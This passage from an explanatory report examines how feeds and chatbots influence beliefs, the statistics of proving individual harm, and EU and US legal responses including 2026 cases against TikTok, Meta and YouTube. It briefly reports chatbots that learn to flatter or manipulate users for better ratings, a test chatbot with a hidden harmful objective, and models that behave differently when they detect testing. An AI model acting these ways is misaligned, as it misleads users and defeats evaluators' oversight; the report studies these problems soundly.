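A count of manipulative messages is therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot influences people's views. The man's chatbot might well score close to zero, since agreeing with the user is not one of the eight tactics. The evaluation could not have detected a gradual effect on him either, because it measured opinions after one short conversation. The researchers also say they did not study companionship or mental health.

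Testing the chatbot case properly would require a comparison like the ones for feeds. A company could give some users a chatbot trained to win approval and others a version trained without that reward, then follow both groups for a year. The three-week experiment on sycophancy described earlier is a step in this direction, though its chatbots differed in their instructions rather than their training.

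### What message checks can catch

Checking single messages is still worthwhile. If someone says goodnight to a companion chatbot and it replies that it will be lonely and hurt if they go, one can criticise that reply without an experiment or a year of logs. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some had an interface that labelled manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words and explained whose purpose they might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without this help.

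Such a tool needs a specific tactic to label. An early version of the interface could label flattery, so it might catch some of the replies to the man about his brother. Many others would be sympathetic and plausible, and the problem would be how seldom the chatbot said anything else. Smith and colleagues also wanted to help users follow manipulation as it built up, so their first prototype had a panel that kept a running list of the tactics in a conversation. The 12 people who tried it rarely used the panel and found it overwhelming, although they did look at labels on individual messages. The final version replaced the panel with a simpler summary. So even when software can track a pattern, it may be hard to get people to look at it.

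### From 4% to 5%

Suppose an experiment shows convincingly that a design does harm. That still leaves a difficulty for anyone who wants to prove that it harmed them. Imagine a service with ten million users, where 4% would suffer some harm in a year under a reasonable alternative design and 5% suffer it under the actual one. The design has produced 100,000 extra cases:

5% of 10,000,000 − 4% of 10,000,000 = 500,000 − 400,000 = 100,000

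But 500,000 people have suffered the harm, and nothing marks out the 100,000. For any one of them, the chance that the design was the cause is

(5% − 4%) / 5% = 20%

Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether something causes a type of harm, from individual or specific causation, whether it caused this person's harm. Here the evidence of general causation is very strong, but the same evidence shows that each affected user would probably have suffered the harm anyway. The earlier figures for the medicine are slightly more favourable to the woman, with a 20 in 60, or one in three, chance that the formula made the difference for her.

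In an ordinary civil case, the person suing has to show a more than 50% chance that the defendant caused the harm. If the only evidence is statistical, they have to show that the design more than doubled the risk.

| Risk with the design (4% without it) | Extra cases among 10 million users | Chance that the design caused a given case |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 40,000 | 9% |
| 5% | 100,000 | 20% |
| 6% | 200,000 | 33% |
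| 8% | 400,000 | 50% |
| 12% | 800,000 | 67% |

If every affected user sued and courts applied this test mechanically, a company that caused 200,000 cases would pay nothing, while one that caused 800,000 would pay all 1.2 million affected users, including 400,000 whom its design had not harmed. So a rule meant to be fair in individual cases can work badly when a design affects millions of people slightly. A regulator that wants the design changed does not need to know which users the design harmed.

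The 20% figure assumes that the design never protects anyone, which may be wrong. Suppose it spares 100,000 people who would have come to harm under the alternative. To reach the same total of 500,000, it must have harmed 200,000 others, so the chance for each affected user is 40%. The experiment would produce the same results. The figure also counts a harm only if it would not have happened anyway within the year. If the design brought some people's harm forward from November to March, it affected more people than the subtraction shows. Either error would make 20% too low, so if the 4% and the 5% are accurate, 20% is a minimum for the group as a whole.

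The third assumption is that we know nothing that distinguishes one affected user from another. Suppose all 100,000 extra cases occur among the one million heaviest users, and everyone else's risk stays at 4%. The risk among heavy users is then 14%, and the chance that the design caused an affected heavy user's case is 10/14, or 71%. For an affected light user, the chance is zero. Researchers would have to identify heavy users from their behaviour before the experiment, because the design itself may turn people into heavy users.

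The woman might also bring evidence about her own case, showing that she trusted her doctor until the feed changed, that nobody in her life had spoken against the medicine, and that she repeated arguments from particular videos when she stopped taking it. Not all courts treat a doubled risk as a strict threshold, and some apply other tests, such as whether the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. But her evidence still has to show why she probably isn't among the 400,000, and gradual influence leaves few clear moments to point to.

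### What outsiders would need

Small differences in risk take large experiments to detect. Researchers need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5% at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. With a sample the size of the 2026 study of X, split evenly, they would miss the rise about six times in ten. A company that gave each design to a million of its ten million users could measure the difference to within about 0.06 percentage points.

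Working independently of the platform has other drawbacks. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants' own reports that they had kept to their assigned feed. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they took extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds, and their method worked only in a web browser. Neither team could have known whether X changed its algorithm during the study.

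Working with a company solves some of these problems and creates others. Under the terms of the 2020 project, Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics controlled the analysis and the text. But Iyer quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who considered the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. The academics also had to register their plans in advance, while Meta did not have to register changes to its ranking. Bagchi and colleagues report that the timing and exact effects of most of the 63 emergency changes are still not public, and they warn that a company could improve its algorithm while it knows that researchers are watching. Chatbot tests have a related problem, because Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so test results may not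 show how a model behaves with customers.

To check a claim like the woman's, outsiders would need at least four kinds of record:

- which version of the system each user had, and when
- what it showed or said to them, in order
- a dated log of changes to the ranking or the model
- the results of the company's own tests, including tests of designs it rejected

Companies hold all of these, at least in principle, but they often lack data on the outcome. A platform can count minutes and clicks, but it doesn't normally know whether someone has stopped taking a medicine or speaking to a brother. To find out, somebody would have to ask users about their lives before and after a test, or link the company's records to medical ones with the users' consent. Meta already surveys some teenagers about bullying, so a company could ask a random sample of users in each version of a test about their sleep,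 health or family.

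## Material distortion and systemic risk in European Union law

European Union law can restrict manipulative design without proof that a company meant to manipulate anyone or that the design harmed a particular user. The AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, even if their makers intended no harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers' decisions about products. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces and requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design creates. The European Commission has used this duty to challenge infinite scroll, autoplay and engagement-based ranking.

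### The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It forbids companies to sell or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. It deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. It has the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or a group.
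3. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban became broader during the negotiations:

| Version | Technique | Distortion of behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | Subliminal | Must be the purpose | Physical or psychological |
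| Council draft, 2022 | Subliminal | Objective or effect | Physical or psychological |
| Final Act, 2024 | Subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Objective or effect | Any significant harm |

A company that ranks videos by predicted watch time has no aim concerning anyone's medicine. That might have been a complete defence under the 2021 wording, but under the final wording an effect on people's behaviour is enough.

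Recital 29, one of the introductory passages that explain the Act's purpose, supports this reading. It covers significant harm that nobody intended, provided that the harm results from the manipulative practice, and it includes harms that build up over time. But it makes allowance for companies where the distortion comes from factors outside the AI system that they could not control or reasonably foresee. Friends talking the woman out of taking her medicine would probably be such a factor, but the order of her videos would not, because the company chose the formula.

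If "purposefully" means that someone must have chosen the technique in order to manipulate people, the intention requirement returns for every technique that isn't subliminal. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, interpret the word more loosely. They include techniques that objectively aim to undermine people's autonomy, which resembles Klenk's idea that an aim can be the function of a design. They also cover systems that learn manipulative techniques nobody designed. A model could learn them from the many examples in its training data, or because manipulating people gets it better ratings, as Williams and colleagues saw in their experiments. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret "purposefully" more strictly.

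### The feed and the chatbot under the ban

The woman could see and hear every video, so none of them was subliminal in the ordinary sense, and none contained anything false. Her best argument would be that ranking by predicted engagement is itself a purposefully manipulative technique. That argument would be difficult to make against many feeds, because the guidelines treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion where the algorithm is transparent and users control their preferences. A company that never explained what its formula rewards could not easily rely on that allowance, although secrecy alone would not make the ranking manipulative.

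The chatbot is a stronger candidate because a model that has learned from human ratings to agree with people is close to the guidelines' own example. A critic would still have to show that agreeing with people is a manipulative technique and not just a product fault.

The requirement of a decision is easier to meet in the feed case because the woman decided to stop taking a drug, although she would struggle to prove that she would otherwise have continued. The final Act also mentions groups, so someone could argue instead that the formula distorted the behaviour of its users as a group, which a randomised comparison could show. It is unclear whether a court would find that an effect on 20 people in every 1,000, as in the earlier example, appreciably impairs the group's ability to decide.

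The ban does not cover a change of belief until it leads to a decision of this kind. The man became certain that his brother was malicious and then did not call him for several months, but he may never have decided to stop calling.

As for harm, recital 29 mentions serious effects on physical or psychological health and on financial interests. Giving up a prescribed drug could easily qualify, but losing touch with a brother might not unless it damaged the man's mental health.

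| Condition | Feed case | Chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Doubtful | Plausible on the guidelines' reading |
| Objective or effect | Met if a comparison of designs shows an effect | Met if a comparison of designs shows an effect |
| Impaired decision | Plausible, but hard to prove for one user | Doubtful |
| Significant harm | Likely, depending on the drug | Uncertain |

Krook, a legal scholar at the University of Antwerp, reaches a similar conclusion about chatbots. He argues that the Act covers harms that accumulate but is unlikely to prevent the harm done by prolonged conversations. He is mainly concerned with therapy chatbots. Giving a chatbot a name, a face and a friendly manner makes people trust it more, and someone who depends on it emotionally is easier to influence. That person is seeking support from a company that wants revenue. In one case he cites, a chatbot gave weight-loss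 advice to a person with an eating disorder. A regulator could identify that reply as harmful, but not the seemingly insignificant replies that also worry him.

Under the wording on accumulation, such harm is not outside the ban just because it develops slowly. But the man would have to point to a manipulative technique, a decision and a significant harm, and the guidelines offer him much help only with the first.

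### Hidden stimuli and hidden intentions

Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the 2021 proposal's central concepts of subliminal techniques, vulnerable groups and transparency. Cohen argues that a ban on subliminal techniques targets hidden content, whereas manipulators usually hide their intentions. A film that flashed pictures of diseased lungs for a millisecond would hide its content, but a tobacco company that pays influencers to include cigarettes in their posts hides only the reason the cigarettes are there. The final Act partly answers this criticism by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban.

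Cohen's criticism about vulnerability still applies. The proposal separately banned systems that exploit the weaknesses of specific groups, defined by age or disability. Cohen argues that the real danger of machine learning is its ability to find out what makes a particular individual easy to influence. Article 5(1)(b) of the final Act adds people in a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. But someone who sleeps badly or is in the middle of a family quarrel may not belong to any of these groups, even though a feed or a chatbot may respond to exactly those facts about them.

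Cohen's alternative would not straightforwardly cover the feed either. It builds on Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which requires an intention that nobody at the company had.

Another way to broaden the ban is to interpret "subliminal" more widely. In the usual scientific sense, a subliminal stimulus is strong enough to affect behaviour but too weak for the person to notice. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, argue that banning only such stimuli would achieve little, because their effects are weak and seem to vanish within about a tenth of a second, and they appear to trigger only actions that a person already intends. Whether a stimulus is noticeable may also vary between people and with how tired a person is.

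The narrow reading would also leave out the techniques that worry people most. When drivers were about to log off, Uber sent them messages such as "You are $6 away from making $40 in net earnings". In a 2014 experiment, reordering the same 30 search results shifted voting preferences by more than 20%, and many participants did not notice. Bermúdez and colleagues add the example of recommender systems that reinforce outrage or unfavourable comparisons with other people because these keep users engaged. People can see the content in all these examples but may not notice how it influences them.

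Bermúdez and colleagues, whose work Huawei funded, therefore propose a definition that draws on the recital of the 2022 draft. That recital covered techniques that impair people's autonomy in ways they are not consciously aware of, or cannot control or resist even when they are aware. They offer the definition as an ethical guide for designers and do not claim that following it guarantees legal compliance. They also want to avoid a definition so broad that every company whose software influences a decision would have to carry out extensive checks.

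The broader reading would help the woman considerably, because the word "purposefully" applies to manipulative and deceptive techniques but not to subliminal ones. If a gradual change in her recommendations counted as subliminal because she could not notice its direction, the company's purpose would not matter. However, the draft recital referred to "other subliminal techniques", while the final recital 29 refers to "other manipulative or deceptive techniques", which suggests that "subliminal" now means only stimuli that people cannot perceive. The guidelines are slightly more favourable to the broader reading, since their examples of subliminal techniques include misdirecting someone's attention.

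### A test built around purchases

Lawmakers took much of the AI Act's language from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under the directive's general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care that a trader owes consumers and materially distorts their economic behaviour, or is likely to. Material distortion means appreciably impairing a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so causing a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. The directive defines a transactional decision as one about whether and how to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right over it.

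This works well for a subscription that is hard to cancel, because a court can identify the product, the moment of decision and the information the company obscured. A free feed mainly takes the woman's time, and she seldom decides at a single moment to spend another hour on it. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive tries to solve this by treating a decision to continue using a service as transactional, for instance by scrolling through a feed. If a court agreed, her late-night viewing would fall within the directive.

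The directive helps much less with what she came to believe. If she stopped buying her medicine, that would literally be a decision not to purchase a product, but the directive covers practices directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, and the company was supplying an app, not medicine. The man's estrangement involves no transaction.

The directive also normally judges a practice by its effect on the average consumer, whom EU law takes to be reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Cumulative influence may not affect that person. If 20 people in every 1,000 stop taking a medicine because of a ranking formula, the other 980 decide as they would have anyway. The directive allows a court to consider the average member of a vulnerable group instead, if the trader could reasonably foresee that the practice would affect only that group. The company would then need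 to know, or be able to know, who was at risk. The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to address some of these gaps.

### A ban on manipulative interfaces

Article 25 of the DSA appears to offer a simpler solution. It prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not mention purchases or significant harm. According to a recital, dark patterns can have this result "either on purpose or in effect", so the ban does not depend on a company's intentions.

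But the ban does not apply to practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or by the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Since most platform users are consumers whose personal data the platforms process, this exception could exclude most of the practices that people complain about. Oddly, the more broadly the Commission interprets "transactional decision", the less Article 25 covers. If continuing to scroll is a transactional decision, infinite scroll falls under the older directive, which uses an average-consumer standard and focuses on products.

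The ban still has some uses. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly because users could buy a blue checkmark that misled others into thinking X had verified the account. That checkmark was visible on the screen. It is less clear whether the order of a feed is part of its "interface", or whether a sequence of videos can manipulate someone when each screen looks ordinary.

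### Systemic risks

Article 34 of the DSA instead requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must also do this before launching features likely to have a critical effect on these risks. The risks include illegal content, threats to fundamental rights, elections and public health, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Companies must consider how their recommender systems affect these risks, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks.

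A company can therefore break the law even if none of its outputs breaks a rule and no victim is identified. This avoids the problem of individual causation. If a company ignored evidence that its formula led more people to stop taking a medicine, the Commission would not need to know which users had stopped because of it.

A breach of these duties doesn't establish that the company manipulated any user. The DSA lets people seek compensation for damage caused by a breach, but the woman would have to prove that the formula had changed her own decision. Small services are also exempt from these duties, however much they influence their users.

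### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission first applied these duties to addictive design in a case against TikTok. In preliminary findings on 6 February 2026, it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it, and its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission wanted TikTok to introduce effective breaks, disable infinite scroll over time and change the recommender system.

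TikTok called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. A final decision could lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped to reach a turnover of $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

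On 10 July the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026). It said that teenagers could easily dismiss Meta's default time limits, and that parental controls worked only for parents with enough technical skill and time. It wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, and to make its recommender systems "less engagement-oriented". The objection to easily dismissed limits is consistent with the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which limits that were harder to override reduced use.

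These findings mostly concern how long people use the apps. Further findings against TikTok on 6 November come much closer to the feed case. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (European Commission), the Commission objected that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more similar videos TikTok recommends, even if they are about sadness, isolation or body image. It called the result a "rabbit hole". A Commission official said the investigation was "addressing a business model", according to Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

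Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines how TikTok's own risk report treats "Concentrated Content", meaning repeated videos on one theme. TikTok accepts in the report that watching them may harm people's well-being even if every video follows its rules. To reduce the risk, it uses "dispersion" models meant to break up such series, but it does not disclose how much repetition they allow.

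Isola's most useful criticism concerns the evidence that these measures work. TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, based partly on how many videos about suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges it removed for breaking its rules. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether someone is still getting a fifth video in a row on the same theme. TikTok is using a check on individual videos as evidence about the sequence users see. Isola also finds little information on whether recommendations become more extreme or whether such sequences keep people watching for longer, both of which the woman would need to know.

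The same reasoning could cover the woman's own videos, about sleep, fasting and bad doctors, because the legal duty extends to public health as well as mental well-being. However, the Commission did not emphasise these themes.

### Whether the findings will survive in court

Julian Morgan argues in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that the addictive-design findings have a weak legal basis. A public authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to know what the rule requires. Articles 34 and 35 do not define addictive design or mention autoplay and infinite scroll. Morgan doubts that Meta could have worked out from a duty to reduce systemic risks that it had to switch off autoplay by default. The Commission could have published guidelines on reducing this kind of risk, as it did for the protection of minors, but chose to bring individual cases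 first. Morgan considers compulsive use a serious harm but objects to how the Commission is dealing with it.

This is a serious objection to the changes the Commission wants, but a weaker one to the finding that the companies assessed their risks badly. Recital 83 of the DSA mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions, so the companies had some warning to study it. A court could rule that the law does not require Meta to disable autoplay and still hold that Meta should not have ignored data on how long teenagers use Instagram at night.

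Morgan also suspects that the preliminary findings serve mainly to open negotiations. Companies can propose binding commitments to change their design, which would spare both sides years of litigation but leave the meaning of Articles 34 and 35 unsettled.

By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no final decision on addictive design or rabbit holes for either TikTok or Meta. A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram was still open in July. On 3 December the Commission issued new preliminary findings against Meta, but these concern scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, European Commission, 2026). The case against X took about 17 months from preliminary findings to a fine. At that pace, the Commission would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027, on Meta's in December 2027 and on TikTok's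 rabbit holes in April 2028, with appeals to follow.

### Systemic risk from chatbots

These cases would not obviously help the man with the chatbot. The DSA's rules for platforms apply to services that spread their users' content to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot does not clearly fit that description. The AI Act separately requires the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply.

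The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that these companies must always assess, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The means include persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. The code particularly emphasises conversations with several exchanges, and influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect.

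This definition covers beliefs as well as behaviour, so it suits the chatbot case better than Article 5 in that respect. A company following the code could reasonably test whether its model makes people surer of false beliefs over many conversations. But "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that somebody is using the model to carry out a plan, such as influencing an election. A company could therefore read the definition as excluding a chatbot that affects a large population without any such plan, by tending to agree with millions of people about their separate quarrels. Meta, whose method for making chatbots more engaging is the best documented, declined to sign the code in 2025. It must still comply with the Act if its models are powerful enough, but it can demonstrate compliance in another way.

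## Defective design, unfairness and free speech in United States law

The United States has no general federal law defining manipulation by a feed or a chatbot, so courts mostly apply older rules against misleading claims, unfair business practices and carelessly designed products. These rules seldom require proof that a company meant to manipulate anyone. In 2026 Meta lost two trials over harm to young users and agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle a third. But plaintiffs have done best when they argued that features such as autoplay kept users on an app regardless of what they were watching. That argument applies much better to the woman's late nights with the video feed than to her new opinion of her doctor.

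### Deceptive and unfair practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, explained in a 1983 policy statement that a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It involves a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
- It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
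- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices about a product.

A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. Under a definition that Congress added in 1994, it must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The videos in the feed case were truthful, so a deception claim would have to concern what the company said about its feed. Companies describe their feeds in favourable terms. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, quotes YouTube's position that its feed conveys to users that they will probably find the videos "interesting and enriching". Suppose a company advertised its feed this way while its own tests showed that the ranking led people to stop taking a medicine after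 seeing a one-sided set of stories. The FTC could argue that the advertisement was misleading. But the company could then keep the ranking formula and change the advertisement, and an advertisement that promised only "videos picked for you" would be hard to challenge as deceptive.

The unfairness test suits the feed better. In the earlier example, 20 more people in every 1,000 stop taking a medicine under one ranking formula than under another. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to many people or creates a significant risk of concrete harm. The agency would therefore not have to identify the 20 people affected.

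People can avoid a harm only if they have some reason to expect it, and the woman had no easy way to see where her recommendations were heading. This weakens the reply the company would make, that she could have avoided the harm by closing the app or asking a pharmacist. In its 1980 statement, the FTC described its target as sellers who create or exploit "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking", which is close to a definition of manipulation.

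The benefits are harder to judge. It makes sense to compare the first formula with the alternative, not with having no app. If the first formula gives people only a few more minutes of viewing, that is a small benefit compared with the harm of 20 in every 1,000 giving up a drug they need. But some of the 20 may have been right to stop, and their better health would be a benefit of the formula.

The man who fell out with his brother would probably fail at the first step, because under the 1980 statement emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. He also couldn't sue under Section 5 himself, since only the FTC can enforce it. Most states have similar laws that their attorneys general, and often consumers, can enforce.

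The FTC's best-known cases about manipulative design involve purchases. In September 2025, for example, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. A case about how a feed affects people's beliefs would go well beyond these purchase cases.

### Suing over the design instead of the post

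Product liability law makes companies pay for injuries that their defective products cause. A product has a design defect if it is dangerous even when the factory makes it exactly as planned, like a ladder with its rungs too far apart. In many states, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A claim of negligent design instead depends on whether the company took as much care as a reasonable designer would have.

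Someone who sues over a feed's defective design challenges features such as autoplay, infinite scroll or the recommendation system, and doesn't have to name a harmful post. They compare the feed with an alternative design, as researchers do in a randomised experiment.

This also helps them get around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If the woman sued over a video about fasting, the company would answer that the video's creator was responsible, but the company itself made the autoplay feature.

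A platform's design can be questioned separately from its content, even though nobody would scroll for hours without content. A casino's customers come for the games, but we can still ask whether the casino should have removed the clocks. The distinction between design and content is much weaker for recommendations, because a recommendation system affects people mainly through what it recommends.

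Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. The Third Circuit held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did protect Facebook's ranking of extremist posts. If the woman complained that her feed was full of stories about bad doctors, her case would stand a better chance in Pennsylvania (Third Circuit) than in South Carolina (Fourth Circuit). She would face less difficulty in either state if she complained that autoplay kept her up until 1 a.m.

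Companies also can't use Section 230 to avoid a trial by appealing early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, turned away such an appeal by Meta. It said Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A jury considered the design argument in the Los Angeles case mentioned earlier. The plaintiff, K.G.M., who was 20 at the time of the trial, said that her addiction to social media had worsened her mental health. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, which they said made people use the platforms for longer and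 less intentionally.

In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), the jury found that YouTube was negligent in its design or operation and that this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. It also found that YouTube knew, or should have known, that its service was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise this. The jury concluded that a reasonable company would have warned of the danger, and that the lack of a warning was also a substantial factor in the harm.

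None of the questions mentions manipulation, an intention to harm or a particular video. The question about whether users would realise the danger comes close to hidden influence, but it concerns what the company should have known about its users, not whether the company tried to hide anything.

Causation was the main difficulty. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s troubles had other causes, including a difficult home life. But under California law, something is a substantial factor if it contributes more than trivially to the harm, even if it is not the only cause. The jurors could accept much of what Meta said about her home and still find against the company. They could also consider her own history, so they did not have to rely on population figures of the kind that would imply a 20% chance that the design caused any one user's harm.

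According to MLex, K.G.M.'s lawyers said that ten of the twelve jurors sided with her after nine days of deliberation. Meta had to pay 70% of the $6 million in damages and YouTube the rest. Half of the total was punitive damages, which California allows only for malice, oppression or fraud, so the jury found more than carelessness. Malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety.

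In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict. She found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reported. Jurors had repeatedly been told not to consider content, according to Sunil (2026) in *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*. Meta called K.G.M.'s legal theory an improper attempt to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment, and said it expected to win on appeal. YouTube had argued at the trial that it isn't a social media platform. Both companies appealed in July.

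Kuhl's reasoning would support a claim by the woman over her late viewing, although she is an adult and the jury's finding about danger concerned minors. It would not support a claim over her distrust of her doctor, because that distrust almost certainly depended on the content she saw. A verdict about compulsive use does not settle whether a feed changes what people believe.

### New Mexico and the other states

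States can sue on behalf of their residents, which reduces the problem of proving who suffered harm. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $375 million, or $5,000 for each violation. MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reported that the penalty was for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook and exposing young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm.

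A judge then ruled in August that Meta had also created a public nuisance, an old legal category for unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as clean water or a passable road. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026), the judge found that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep people, especially teenagers, on its platforms for longer. He also found that these features contributed to higher rates of depression, self-harm and eating disorders, and that the platforms put added pressure on schools and the police.

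The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment. In individual lawsuits, a court would have to decide which teenagers would have been depressed anyway, but a treatment programme can help all of them without settling that question. The judge also treated the intention to raise engagement as part of the wrong, though Meta might have offered it as an excuse.

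Meta disagreed with the ruling, said it works hard to keep people safe and promised to appeal. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, welcomed the judgment but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do to protect children online, according to Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026).

A larger case began in federal court in Oakland in August, with four states going first. They accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding this from the public, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. In *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers noted that neither side had identified the statements at issue in the deception claims, and she ordered the states to list them before the trial. A deception claim requires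 a particular statement or omission by the company, but not a harmful post.

The trial ended after about a week, when Meta agreed to settle with 47 states. The Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that Meta would introduce a hard cap on children's daily use, pauses, stronger parental controls and limits on "like" counts, and stop sending push notifications during school hours. Most of these changes limit how long children use the apps or what kinds of content they see. None of the listed changes would alter what the ranking formula rewards.

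| Proceeding in 2026 | Main claims | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube | Negligent design, failure to warn | $6 million | March verdict; both companies appealed |
| New Mexico against Meta, jury | Misrepresenting the platforms' safety | $375 million | March verdict |
| New Mexico against Meta, judge | Public nuisance | $567 million | August ruling; Meta said it would appeal |
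| States against Meta | Addictive design, deception, children's data | About $17 billion | August settlement |

In October a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation, according to Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). This was the largest award of the year against Meta, but it did not concern addictive design. It came in the separate case in which a jury found that Meta had lied willfully.

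### Whether ranking is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restrictions and limits lawsuits that would punish it. Companies argue that ranking posts is an editorial choice, like a newspaper's choice of what to put on its front page.

The platforms' best authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how platforms remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority said that platforms such as Facebook express themselves when they apply their own content standards to their main feeds. The majority left open how to treat algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same question about an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts they will like.

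A California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors has forced courts to consider whether such feeds are protected speech. NetChoice, a trade group, challenged the law first. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let the restrictions on feeds stand in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, in an opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson. The court said each company would have to bring its own challenge, because some feeds may express a platform's message while others mostly reflect what users seem to prefer. Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately.

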